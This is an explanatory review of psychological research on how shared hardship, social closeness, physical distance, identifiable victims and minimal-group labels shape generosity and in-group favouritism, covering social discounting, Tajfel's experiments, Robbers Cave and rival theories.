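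In a second study, 51 students watched a stranger who seemed ill being assigned 45 minutes of tedious work. He was playing a part for the experimenters, who had adapted the set-up from Valdesolo and DeSteno's tapping experiment. Sixteen of the students stayed to do some of his work. Those who felt more compassion for him spent longer helping, and the students who had suffered more again described themselves as more compassionate.

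These results link suffering to helping only through a chain of associations, so the overall link may be weak. Lim and DeSteno found that adversity was associated with empathic concern, and empathic concern with "compassion", but those last two are nearly the same thing, since both were questionnaire scores for how much people say they care about others in need. People who feel things strongly may also remember their hardships as more severe, which would produce the association between adversity and empathic concern even if suffering hadn't changed anyone.

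Later work has found smaller effects. *Investigating the role of adversity and benevolence beliefs in predicting prosociality* (Lim, Poulin and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,157 Americans over time. Participants reported whether they thought people were basically good and, a year later, what hardships they had been through since. Hardship was associated with more volunteering and charitable activity only among those who thought well of other people, and this pattern explained about 1 per cent of the variation in charitable activity. The results for changes in behaviour were less consistent, and hardship was followed by less charitable activity among people with the lowest opinion of others.

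Lim and colleagues suggest that people help partly because they expect others to return the kindness. People may also help to repay kindness they have received. *Guilt underlies compassion among those who have suffered adversity* (Lim and DeSteno, 2023) links the compassion of people who have suffered to guilt, perhaps about the support others gave them.

Suffering in childhood may be different. *Childhood predictors of charitable giving and helping across 22 countries*, a paper from the Global Flourishing Study, cites a meta-analysis that linked stress early in life to less helpful behaviour in adulthood, and other studies that found more empathy or no effect. PsyPost's *Childhood adversity associated with increased emotional response to others suffering in adulthood* (2023) describes research linking early adversity to greater personal distress at others' suffering. The researchers say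 this distress may not lead people to help more.

### Can both be true?

The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because Ruttan and colleagues found harsher judgements only of people who gave up or behaved badly. Lim and DeSteno's ill stranger asked to leave but agreed to stay and do the work when the experimenter hesitated, so he was coping, like the bullied teenager who endured. Disaster victims haven't failed at anything either. A woman who has stopped drinking might answer calls on a helpline and still be scathing about a friend who relapses.

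The studies also define experience differently. Ruttan and colleagues studied people who had faced the same ordeal as the person they judged, whereas Lim and DeSteno added up hardships of every kind. This may explain an apparent contradiction about timing. People who were still tired or unemployed were the most forgiving of others in the same position, but Lim and DeSteno found that people with more recent hardships had slightly less empathic concern in general (r = −.19). Someone in a crisis may understand a fellow sufferer very well but have little attention left for anyone else. The link between recent hardship and lower concern is itself uncertain, because in a survey of 359 people, Lim and colleagues found slightly more concern among those with more hardships in the past year.

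We know least about how people judge others when they themselves failed to cope. In the first two studies, everyone who had been through the ordeal had completed it, and the formerly unemployed had all found work. If people are harsh because they know they succeeded, those who gave up should be more forgiving. In the bullying study, the 46 participants who said they had fought back when they were bullied showed a slight tendency to feel more compassion for the violent teenager. Ruttan and colleagues rightly decline to conclude anything from so few people.

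## How do closeness and distance change what people feel and give?

Closeness describes a relationship, unlike similarity and shared experience, which describe what another person is like. Two people who have never met can have the same tastes and have gone through the same kind of divorce. Researchers usually study closeness as social distance, meaning how close a person feels to someone else. This differs from physical distance, since a person can feel close to a sister who lives abroad.

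### Social discounting

In *Social Discounting* (2006), the psychologists Jones and Rachlin introduced the standard way to measure the effect of social distance on giving. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their dearest friend or relative at number 1 to an acquaintance at number 100. They then make a series of choices between money for themselves and $75 for the person at a given rank. In a typical version, the amount for themselves falls from $85 to $5 in steps of $10. If a participant would keep $45 rather than have person number 10 receive $75, but would give up $35, researchers record the midpoint, $40, as the amount she will forgo for that person.

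Jones and Rachlin found that the amount people forgo falls with social distance along a hyperbola:

v = V / (1 + kN)

Here v is the amount the participant would give up, and N is the recipient's rank on the list. V is that amount for someone at zero distance, and k measures how steeply the amount falls with distance. If k were zero, the participant would give up as much for an acquaintance as for a best friend.

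*Social discounting and anti-/pro-sociality* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports an average log k of −2.37 across 44 results. If that is a natural logarithm, k is about 0.09, which fits other published values much better than the 0.004 that base 10 would give. For example, *What Makes You Generous?*, a study of Chinese students, found a k of 0.044 for those raised in the countryside and 0.074 for those raised in cities.

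With V set at $75 and the average k, the formula gives these amounts.

| Recipient's rank (N) | Amount forgone (v) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $69 |
| 2 | $63 |
| 5 | $51 |
| 10 | $39 |
| 20 | $26 |
| 50 | $13 |
| 100 | $7 |

Generosity halves by about the eleventh-closest person. It falls by $30 between the closest person and the 10th-closest, but by only $6 between the 50th and the 100th.

The exact shape of the curve probably doesn't mean much, because the steps between ranks aren't equal. A man may feel far closer to his wife than to his best friend, but notice no difference between the sixtieth and sixty-first people on his list. The hyperbola also doesn't always fit best. In *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, Liu, Derrington and colleagues (2023) fitted three curves to the choices of French and Chinese students, and for each nationality a different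 curve fitted better than the hyperbola.

Generosity in these studies doesn't appear to depend on the money being imaginary. *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* reports similar rates of discounting for real and hypothetical rewards, and the meta-analysis found no evidence of a difference either. Liu and colleagues also used real payments. Their 102 students divided sums of 80 to 120 euros or yuan between themselves and others, and the researchers paid out a tenth of one randomly chosen division. The Chinese students gave 84 per cent to the person closest to them and the French gave 67 per cent. Both groups gave 36 per cent to the twentieth-closest person and 7 or 8 per cent to the person ranked 100th, a stranger whose share went to charity.

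People also care less about the pain of those they are less close to. In *Social discounting of pain*, participants chose between pain for themselves and pain for someone else, and the more severe option was equally often theirs and the other person's. Someone who cared equally about both people would therefore choose pain for the other person half the time. Participants did so in 40 per cent of choices when the other was the person closest to them, 50 per cent for the fifth-closest person and 57 per cent for the forty-fifth-closest. On average, they gave more weight to the closest person's pain than to their own, but this extra concern had gone by the fifth-closest person.

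People differ a good deal in how steeply their generosity falls with social distance. According to the meta-analysis, those whose generosity falls more steeply behave less helpfully on other measures (r = −.23), although this accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* notes that generosity hardly falls with social distance among people who have given a kidney to a stranger.

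### Extra generosity towards family

Relatives tend to be near the top of the list, so some of the generosity towards close people might be due to kinship. Rachlin and Jones (2008), in *Altruism Among Relatives and Non-Relatives*, compared relatives and non-relatives at the same social distance and found that participants gave up more for relatives, a difference researchers call the kinship premium. Rachlin and Jones consider it consistent with kin selection, the evolutionary theory that helping relatives can spread the genes they share with the helper.

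Liu and colleagues also found a family premium. Among the 20 closest people, family members received a share about 12 percentage points larger than non-relatives at the same distance. The premium was larger among the Chinese students, but the two nationalities treated non-relatives much the same. This is evidence against the idea that people from collectivist cultures are more generous to everyone. In the meta-analysis, there was also no link between a country's individualism and how steeply its people discount. Discounting seemed less steep in countries where people can more easily choose and change their relationships, but that result was only just statistically significant (p = .045).

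Booysen, Guvuriro and colleagues (2018), in *Putting a premium on altruism*, measured closeness more thoroughly. They had 113 South African students make choices about giving 160 rand to people at seven ranks. The researchers combined ratings of emotional closeness with how long the giver and recipient had known each other, how often they talked and whether they lived together. When the researchers allowed for all this, relatives and friends still received more than neighbours, acquaintances and strangers. Spouses, boyfriends and girlfriends received the largest premium, 45 rand.

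Partners are not usually genetic relatives, so shared genes can't explain that premium directly. Perhaps people feel they owe something to both partners and relatives. Part of each premium may also reflect closeness that the researchers missed, since a ten-point scale measures closeness only roughly. Booysen and colleagues also excluded nearly a fifth of the completed tasks because students had switched back and forth between the selfish and generous options.

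### Is social discounting universal?

*Generalizability is not optional* (Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues, 2019) reports that of 43 groups in comparable studies of social discounting, 40 were American, university students or both. Some researchers have nevertheless treated social discounting almost as a law of human nature.

They therefore adapted the task for 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 people in a rural settlement in Indonesia, many of whom had little schooling, and gave the same version to 40 American undergraduates. Participants listed and ranked the 20 people they felt closest to outside their own household, instead of imagining 100 people. They then made choices about the people at ranks 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The stakes were real and worth between half a day's wage and a full day's wage. The Bangladeshi villagers chose between amounts of rice.

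Tiokhin and colleagues averaged each participant's choices into a generosity score and estimated the effect of social distance while holding need and kinship constant. When the recipient was unrelated to the participant and needier, the American score fell from 0.71 at rank 1 (closest) to about 0.41 at rank 20 (most distant). The score went from 0.67 to about 0.65 in Indonesia and stayed at about 0.15 in Bangladesh. Indonesians gave slightly more to people closer to them, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for recipients' need. In all three places, participants gave more to people needier than themselves than to people better off.

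The task seems to have worked in the villages, although participants there often made inconsistent choices. In Bangladesh, 160 of the 200 participants gave nothing to anyone, which left little room for distance to matter. But the result was the same when the researchers left out people who gave nothing, and the Indonesians gave a lot. Need affected participants' choices, so the choices weren't random. Rankings of closeness also matched another measure of how close participants felt, and both village samples were large enough to detect an effect less than half the size of the American one.

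Participants' explanations fit the results. Most people in every place mentioned need, but the United States was the only place where most mentioned relationships. Bangladeshi villagers told the researchers that people frown on giving to someone who isn't in need because they see it as a claim to superiority. In Indonesia, people are expected to share windfalls, especially with those in need.

Excluding household members may also have mattered. An American student's parents usually live elsewhere and could appear on her list, while a villager's closest relatives may well share his home. If so, the villagers' lists left out the people closest to them. That wouldn't explain why distance made no difference among the people listed, but it means the study can't show that villagers treat their own children like acquaintances, and Tiokhin and colleagues don't claim this. Their results do show that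 people can know whom they feel close to and still decide whom to help mainly by who needs it.

### Do people help close others because they see themselves in them?

According to Batson, closeness matters because people more readily take the perspective of someone they are attached to, which raises their concern and leads them to help for that person's sake. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), proposed instead that people see part of themselves in those they are close to. They called this feeling "oneness" and argued that help prompted by it isn't really selfless.

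In the first study, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close family member, and then imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose one of seven responses, which ranged from doing nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free, with smaller kinds of help, such as offering an apartment guide, in between. The researchers scored each response from 0 to 8.3 by how large a sacrifice other students thought it was.

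The students also rated their empathic concern. To measure oneness, the researchers showed them seven pairs of circles with increasing overlap and asked which pair best represented the relationship. They also asked the students to what extent they would use the word "we" to describe it. The averages were as follows:

| | Near stranger | Acquaintance | Good friend | Family member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
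| Help (0–8.3) | 1.20 | 4.13 | 6.63 | 6.89 |
| Empathic concern (1–7) | 3.04 | 4.36 | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| Oneness (1–7) | 1.52 | 3.16 | 4.52 | 4.57 |

Help correlated with concern (r = .45) and more strongly with oneness (r = .76). When Cialdini and colleagues analysed both together with distress and sadness, oneness accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in help that nothing else explained, and concern accounted for less than 0.5 per cent.

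The second study gave 74 students a harder scenario, in which the person they had described died and left two children without a home. The third involved 263 students and added a trivial need, help with making a phone call. In every situation, concern predicted help, but not once the researchers took oneness into account. This was true even among students who had described a near stranger, which matters because most of Batson's evidence comes from people helping strangers.

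Batson had already accepted that if helper and helped merged in the helper's mind, no one could separate altruism from self-interest. But he doubted that people ever truly merge, "except perhaps in some mystical states", and thought that attachment might even sharpen the sense that the other is a separate person. Cialdini and colleagues answered that they meant people's ideas of who they are can overlap without anyone confusing two bodies, so that a friend's misfortune is partly their own.

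In the same issue of the journal, Batson and colleagues published two experiments. They varied whether the person in need belonged to the participants' group, which should affect how easily participants merge with her. In either case, participants who felt more concern tended to help more, and merging did not explain the link.

Cialdini and colleagues have good evidence that concern is not the only reason people do more for those close to them. In their first study, students felt about as much concern for an acquaintance as for a relative but said they would do far more for the relative. The evidence that this is due to merging, or seeing the other person as part of oneself, is much weaker. Someone who picks heavily overlapping circles to represent herself and her sister may only be reporting that they are close, and closeness is what the researchers had varied. She might take her sister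 in because she trusts her, owes her a favour or would be ashamed to refuse. All the help was also imaginary, and it is easier to say you would take someone in than to do it.

Seeing themselves in their friends wouldn't mean that people help for their own benefit. A father may see much of himself in his daughter and still want her to recover for her sake. To show that his motive is selfish, researchers would need a case in which he could relieve his own discomfort without helping her, as some participants could in Batson's experiments with Elaine.

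A sense of duty could explain much of the same evidence. *Distance, awareness/consideration*, a set of research notes on giving, describes four studies by Law, Campbell and Gaesser in which people judged donations to socially distant others less morally acceptable. When Tiokhin's Indonesian participants mentioned relationships at all, they nearly always mentioned helping family. If partners and relatives do receive more than equally close friends, duty would also explain that. No study described here has separated duty from oneness, but an easy first step would be to ask people what they owe someone as well as how close they feel.

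In Cialdini's third study, closeness made more difference when the need was greater. The average score for help with a phone call rose only from 0.80 for a near stranger to 1.55 for a relative, but for an eviction it rose from 1.77 to 6.95. Cialdini and colleagues point out that evolutionary theory predicts this, because relatives' survival matters more than their convenience. But the options for helping also differed between situations. Apart from missing an exam, no way of helping with the phone call scored above 2.9, so students had little room to score higher for a relative than for a near stranger.

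### Does physical distance matter?

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning, for example, ought to wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer held that the principle applies whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, so people in rich countries ought to help the distant poor too.

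Singer's argument is about what people ought to do, but many readers feel that the child in the pond has a stronger claim on them than a distant famine victim does. Differences other than distance may explain this. The passer-by sees the child directly, may be the only person who can help, can be fairly sure of succeeding, and probably belongs to the child's community. A donor to a famine appeal usually has none of these reasons to act.

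Nagel and Waldmann (2013) tried to separate distance from the things that usually come with it. In five experiments, people judged how strongly someone was obliged to help a victim who was near or far away. Distance had no effect on these judgements once the researchers removed differences in how directly the helper learned of the need, in group membership and in how effective the help would be.

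People may nonetheless give less to faraway causes if they believe distance makes their help less effective. Touré-Tillery and Fishbach (2017), in *Too Far to Help*, found that people expect a donation to have more impact on nearby recipients. They attribute this to metaphorical thinking, in which people treat a donation like a thrown ball that loses force as it travels. Graduates who lived closer to their old university gave it more. They may also have visited more often, which could explain the difference, but experiments that changed only how far away the university seemed had a similar effect. Expected impact statistically accounted for the effect of distance on giving, and how much distance mattered depended on how focused people were on making an impact. The effect does not depend on social distance, according to Chicago Booth's *How Charities Can Get an Edge*.

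These results are compatible with Nagel and Waldmann's. If distance matters because it makes help seem less effective, it should stop mattering when people know the help will be equally effective. The donors' belief is often wrong, since the same amount of money usually achieves more in a poor country than in a rich one.

People also don't always prefer nearby causes. Xu, Rodas and Torelli report five studies in which people who wanted to make a difference to recipients' lives gave more to nearby causes, while people who wanted to see themselves as moral gave more to faraway ones. The second group seemed to be extending their moral regard to more people. According to the Illinois News Bureau, the researchers designed the studies partly to rule out that donors were simply responding to greater poverty abroad. Physical distance therefore seems to matter mostly because of what people believe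 about it and what they want from giving.

### One child or many

Distant victims are often also anonymous, and charities try to overcome this by telling donors about one named child. The identifiable-victim effect is the idea that people give more to one identified person than to victims described by statistics. In a 2007 study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people could give part of their $5 payment to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, and those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14.

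Later evidence suggests that the effect is usually much smaller. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley estimated it at r = .05, or a d of about 0.1. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) then repeated the 2007 study with about 1,000 participants and found essentially no difference. Their result is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original, but it doesn't rule out one as small as Lee and Feeley's, because reliably detecting a d of 0.1 would take roughly 1,600 people in each group.

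Identifying victims might still make distance matter less. *Distance, awareness/consideration* also describes research in which people were less willing to help distant victims only when the victims were unidentified. If that is right, a photograph and a name could partly make up for distance. However, the finding depends on a difference between two effects, which is harder to establish than either effect alone, and one of those effects has failed to replicate.

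## How little does it take for people to favour their own group?

A football fan may help a stranger in his own team's shirt and walk past one in a rival team's shirt, though neither is among the 100 people closest to him. He may help because he feels that he and the stranger share a town, a history and a rival, or simply because they belong to the same group. Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel tried to find out whether group membership alone is enough by creating meaningless groups.

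Tajfel didn't expect these groups to produce favouritism. According to *Mere Membership*, a research review by Dunham (2018), he wanted a baseline without discrimination, to which he could add factors such as rivalry and contact until discrimination appeared. But people already discriminated at the baseline.

### The minimal group experiment

Tajfel described the first experiments in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970), and Tajfel, Billig and colleagues reported them in a psychology journal in 1971. Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* gives the details. The participants were 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one school in Bristol, who took part eight at a time. They first estimated how many dots flashed on a screen. The experimenters then told some boys that they tended to overestimate and others that they tended to underestimate, but assigned these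 labels at random.

Next, each boy decided how much money two other boys would get, knowing only which group each of them belonged to. He could never give anything to himself. The boys knew one another from school, so anonymity prevented them from rewarding their friends. The amounts were in tenths of a penny.

The boys divided the money about as fairly as the options allowed when both recipients belonged to the same group, but when only one recipient was from the boy's own group, a large majority gave that recipient more. No option in this first experiment split the money equally, so every choice favoured someone. But each option had a counterpart that favoured the other recipient by the same amount, so boys with no preference between the groups would have favoured each about equally often.

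### What one payoff matrix reveals

In a second experiment, the boys said which paintings they liked from a set by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told them that they belonged to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group, again at random. This time the payment sheets, or matrices, had 13 options with an equal split in the middle. In one matrix, a boy chose one of these columns:

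| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group member gets | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Out-group member gets | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

Each step to the right gives the in-group member one more point and the out-group member two more. Option 13 is therefore best for both recipients, but it puts the out-group member six points ahead. Option 1 puts the in-group member six points ahead but gives him 12 fewer points than option 13. Option 7 treats them equally.

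*The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness* gives the usual names for these strategies. Choosing option 1 is "maximum difference" and choosing option 7 is "parity". Option 13 gives both "maximum in-group profit" (the most for one's own side) and "maximum joint profit" (the most for the two recipients together). The experimenters used other matrices, in which these two strategies conflict, to tell them apart.

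A single choice is hard to interpret, because a boy who picks option 5 might want his group to be ahead or might just be careless, so researchers also present the matrix with the two recipients swapped. Option 13 then gives the in-group member 25 points and the other recipient 19, which is the most for the in-group, the highest total and the in-group's biggest lead. A boy should pick option 13 in both versions if he cares only about the amount of money, and option 7 in both if he cares only about fairness. If he wants his group to be ahead, he will choose further to the left in the original version than in the swapped one. For example, if he picks option 8 in the original and option 12 in the swapped version, the "pull" of maximum difference on him is 4 out of a possible 12.

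Age of the Sage reports that the boys preferred profit for their own group to profit for everyone, and that a large difference in their group's favour mattered more to them than a high total. In an example from a Lumen Learning textbook, a boy might choose 8 points for his own group and 3 for the other when both could have had 13, which leaves the boy he is favouring with five fewer points.

The example makes the boys sound more single-minded than people in these experiments usually are. Platow, McClintock and Liebrand (1990) point out in *Predicting intergroup fairness and ingroup bias in the minimal group paradigm* that participants also divide money fairly. Someone who wants to be fair but also to put his own side ahead may compromise by choosing option 5 or 6.

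How much people favour their own group also depends on how the experiment is set up. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, summarises a 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, which found that discrimination was stronger when participants believed they had chosen their group or that its members shared a common fate, and weaker when the experimenters had emphasised equality.

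### Do participants only guess what the experimenter wants?

*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of famous experiments in social psychology, objects that participants might reasonably conclude they are supposed to use the group labels. For example, a psychologist tells them they are overestimators, then hands them a payment sheet that describes the recipients only as overestimators and underestimators. The paper notes that participants can't use their ordinary reasons for giving, such as need, merit or past favours, and that the payment matrices draw attention to the contrast between the groups. The Bangladeshi and Indonesian villagers who gave mainly according to need would not have known which recipients were needier.

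Dunham replies that researchers have tested whether participants favour their own group because they think the experimenter wants them to. The researchers explained the procedure thoroughly to people and asked them to predict what participants would do. These people predicted that participants would be fair, so it is unlikely that participants show favouritism to meet the experimenter's perceived wishes.

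That reply is good but incomplete, because people asked for a prediction may give the respectable answer, and someone actually filling in the sheets may notice a hint they wouldn't have thought of in advance.

*Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm* (Maeda and Hashimoto, 2020) provides more indirect evidence. People in minimal groups played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. When participants had to decide intuitively, they cooperated more with in-group members than with out-group members. When the researchers made them deliberate first, either empathically or rationally, the favouritism disappeared. Working out what an experimenter wants takes thought, so if participants had favoured their own group to please the experimenter, time to think should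 not have removed the effect. However, an instruction to think empathically or rationally may itself suggest that the experimenter wants fairness.

Guala and Filippin also found that the effect is fragile. In simple games where one person divides money, the influence of group identity varied from game to game with no clear pattern, and it disappeared when the task became slightly more complex. They conclude that the group label has a framing effect, meaning that it changes how the choice is presented, and that other rules of thumb can easily displace this effect.

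Participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants therefore probably don't explain the whole effect, but the critics are right that its implications are limited. An arbitrary label can sway a decision when people know almost nothing else about the recipients. This doesn't show that the label would matter much if one recipient were hungry or had done most of the work.

### Coloured tokens and smiley faces

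Young children are less likely than students to try to guess what a psychologist hopes to find, although they may be more eager to please. *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes* (Straka, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest studies of minimal groups in children, with 716 four- to six-year-olds in five parts of the United States.

Each child drew a token from a bag containing one orange and one green token, then put on a sticker and wristband in the colour they had drawn. The experimenter checked that the children knew which group they were in. The children then saw eight cartoon children, four from each group, and rated how much they liked each one by pointing to a face on a six-point scale from "really, really don't like" to "really, really like".

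On average, the children rated members of their own colour group 0.31 points higher, a small effect (d = 0.22). If the scores followed a bell curve, which they did only roughly, about 59 per cent of children would prefer their own group and 41 per cent the other.

A study with a design like this one would need about 165 children to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size. The earlier experiments with children that Straka and colleagues cite had a median sample of 94. Small studies are easier to publish when they happen to find a large effect, so the earlier research may make children seem to favour their own group more than they do.

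Straka and colleagues also tested each racial and ethnic group separately. White children clearly preferred their own colour group, by 0.38 points, while Black children's preference of 0.21 points was not significantly different from zero. This doesn't show that minimal groups affect White children but not Black children, because the difference between the two estimates was far from significant. The estimate for Black children is also much less precise, since the analysis included only 94 of them, compared with 281 White children.

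Straka and colleagues also had the same children rate photographs of Asian, Black, Latine and White children. On average, they preferred their own racial group by 0.13 points, but this preference was unrelated to their preference for their own token colour. Dunham, a co-author of the study, had suggested that children might have a general template for "us" and "them", which they apply to whatever groups their society cares about. If so, the children who strongly favoured their own token colour should also have strongly favoured their own race.

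That is evidence against the template, or at least against the idea that it explains much of children's racial bias. It isn't conclusive, because each colour score came from only eight ratings, and noise in the scores could have hidden a real link. Children also learn things about race that they don't learn about orange tokens, such as which groups tend to be richer.

Children can also favour their own group and still share fairly when an equal split is possible. In *Preschoolers Favor Their Ingroup When Resources Are Limited*, children in Singapore shared toys between a member of their own minimal group and a member of the other. When there were two toys, most gave one to each. When there was a third, which they couldn't divide, they tended to give it to the member of their own group.

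Minimal groups affect more than liking and sharing. Dunham lists dozens of reported effects, including greater trust, better memory for faces and more empathy for pain. But most of the experiments described here measure money or liking, and someone can give an in-group member a few extra points without feeling anything for them.

### Do people everywhere do this?

Most of the early participants were British or American, so *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?*, a meta-analysis covering 18 societies, required a specific search for studies from elsewhere.

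Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, ran an online experiment that tracked participants' eye movements through their webcams. As Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise it, participants favoured their own minimal group in every country, but by different amounts. The amount was related to how individualistic the country was and how effective its government was, sometimes in the opposite direction to what earlier theories predict. A 2014 study by Falk and colleagues found less favouritism in Japan than in the United States.

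*Large-scale cross-societal examination of real-and minimal-group biases* (Yang, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan for a larger test, which will compare favouritism towards an arbitrary, or minimal, group with favouritism towards a first cousin and a compatriot. It is a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers know the results. The researchers plan to recruit more than 200 people in each of more than 50 countries through the Psychological Science Accelerator, an international network of laboratories. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues still describe the study as planned, so how favouritism towards a minimal group compares with favouritism towards these real ones remains an open question.

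Yang and colleagues expect to find favouritism in every society, according to Pontificia Universidad Javeriana's description of the project. They expect it to be stronger where people easily join and leave groups, as in the United States or France, than where life centres on the extended family, as in Morocco or Egypt.

They also allow for two opposite relationships between minimal and real groups. People who favour an arbitrary group might also favour their cousins and compatriots more. This could happen if everyone had a general tendency to side with "us" that was stronger in some people than in others. Or people with strong ties to their relatives might care less about a group they joined five minutes ago. If the second is right, people who favour a minimal group more would tend to favour their family or country less.

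### Is it the label or the likeness?

Members of the Klee group share a label, but they also believe they share a taste in paintings. Perhaps they were just favouring people like themselves, as the women who saw the similar Elaine may have done.

Billig and Tajfel (1973) sorted people by coin toss, so that members of a group had no taste in common, and participants still favoured their own group. They thought this favouritism came about "just by inserting the word 'group' into the experimental instructions". Tajfel and Turner (1979) later argued that seeing oneself as similar to or different from other individuals wasn't enough to produce favouritism. They made the group central to social identity theory, which traces favouritism to people's wish to think well of the groups they belong to.

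But even people grouped by a coin toss have something in common, because everyone in a group got the same result. *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (Deschrijver and Ramsey, 2025) used seven preregistered experiments with more than 1,400 people to test whether this similarity is enough to make people favour their own group.

The first experiments used Tajfel's method but never mentioned groups. Participants divided money between two other people, one of whom matched the participant in their estimate of a quantity, their preferred painting or the result of a coin flip. Participants still tended to favour the person who matched them.

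In the last three experiments, participants learned whether another person's judgement was the same as their own and then decided how much money to give. They gave 43.1 per cent more when the judgements matched than when they differed. Ramsey, in *Group bias and discrimination*, suggests that people find a mismatch slightly unpleasant, much as they do when they have to name the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in blue.

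The coin flip is the most informative part because its result gives no reason to think well or badly of anyone. People may favour someone who prefers the same painting because that person seems to have good taste, or someone who gives the same estimate because that person seems to be right. The coin flip is therefore much closer to a pure test of similarity than the Elaine study.

Social identity theorists could reply that participants created the groups themselves. Heads and tails are separate categories, and someone who gets heads may see another person who got heads as part of the same group without any prompting from the experimenter. This is hard to rule out, because any resemblance people can notice could also serve as a group. But if theorists count every such resemblance as a group, the theory no longer explains much about what makes groups special.

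The objection that participants may have guessed what the experimenter wanted also applies here, perhaps more strongly than it did to Tajfel's work. In the last three experiments, agreement was the main thing that changed between decisions, so participants could easily have thought it was supposed to matter. Like the Elaine study, the experiments can't show whether people reward a match or penalise a mismatch, because they compared "same" with "different".

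This evidence doesn't rule out an effect of group labels. Ramsey describes a comparison in which 238 people made decisions about individuals with the same or a different coin result, and another 238 made them about members of groups. The results were "qualitatively similar", meaning that the same pattern appeared in both, though not necessarily with equal strength. He says that he and Deschrijver don't claim that groups are unimportant.

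Dunham cites studies in which people judged members of their own minimal group to be more similar to themselves, although the groups were arbitrary. A label could therefore lead people to favour their group partly by making strangers seem more like themselves. But similarity seems to lead to favouritism even without an explicit label, since infants who haven't been assigned to a group still favour characters who share their preferences.

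Outside the laboratory, similarity seems to matter even among outsiders. idw's *People like to share* (2026) describes a study in 25 countries by psychologists at the University of Cologne. People were more generous towards foreigners when they saw the two countries' cultures and national stereotypes as more similar. A simple division into compatriots and foreigners can't explain why people treated some foreigners better than others. But people may also have been more generous because they trust similar countries more or have friendlier relations with them.

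An experiment with two lotteries would avoid that problem. Participants could draw a group colour from one bag and a number from another, so that each number appeared in both groups. If people favoured those with the same number regardless of colour, this would show that likeness matters even when it cuts across explicit groups.

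## Why do people favour their own group, and does it imply hostility to others?

The minimal group experiments suggest that a label can be enough to make people favour their own group, but they don't explain why. People may favour their group because it competes with others for things they want, because its success makes them feel better about themselves, or because they expect its members to help them in return. These explanations differ on whether people who favour their own group must want other groups to do badly.

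### Competition at Robbers Cave

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif thought groups become hostile when they compete for things that only one of them can have. In 1954 he and his colleagues took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys came from similar families and didn't know one another. The researchers split them into two groups, kept the groups apart for about a week, and then had them compete in a tournament for prizes such as medals and pocket knives. The groups were soon burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins. Relations improved after the researchers arranged problems the boys could only solve together, such as a failure of the camp's water supply.

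If competition is the cause, favouritism should appear when groups want the same scarce thing and fade when they need each other. What happened at the camp seems to fit this, but there was no comparison group of boys who spent the same weeks without competing. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination* (2016) notes that the activities were designed to build teams as well as conflict, so team spirit alone could have produced some of the favouritism. With only two groups, a few aggressive boys could also have influenced how the others behaved.

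In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the writer Gina Perry describes an earlier attempt by Sherif that failed, at a camp in New York State in 1953. The boys had made friends before the researchers divided them. Staff played pranks, hoping each group would blame the other, but the boys came to suspect the staff, and Sherif abandoned the study. Perry argues that the staff at Robbers Cave also encouraged the conflict.

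Competition probably makes groups more hostile, but the Robbers Cave study is weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests. Competition can't be the only source of favouritism, because Tajfel's schoolboys favoured their own group although the groups had no prize to compete for.

### Self-regard or reciprocity?

Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory starts from the idea that people's groups are part of how they see themselves. A group's standing depends on comparison with other groups, so people can feel better about themselves by putting their own group ahead. *Self-esteem, ingroup favoritism, and outgroup evaluations* (Rivera, Vu and Backstrom, 2024) describes the hypothesis that people get self-esteem from their group being different in a good way, which leads them to favour that group. A link between self-esteem and favouritism would not prove this, since people who think well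 of themselves may simply think well of whatever belongs to them.

The theory also predicts that people will care about the gap between the groups, not only about how much their own group gets. This fits the behaviour of the boys who accepted less money for their own group to put it further ahead.

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi proposed a different explanation, bounded generalised reciprocity. A villager who lends a neighbour a ladder may later get help from someone else in the village. If she refuses to lend it, others may hear and stop helping her. The reciprocity is "generalised" because the return can come from anyone in the group, and "bounded" because it applies only within the group. Yamagishi argued that people have come to treat any group as a system of this kind, even one an experimenter has just invented.

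This could explain Tajfel's results too. None of the boys could pay himself, but each would receive whatever the others awarded him. A boy who expected everyone to favour their own group therefore had a reason to do the same.

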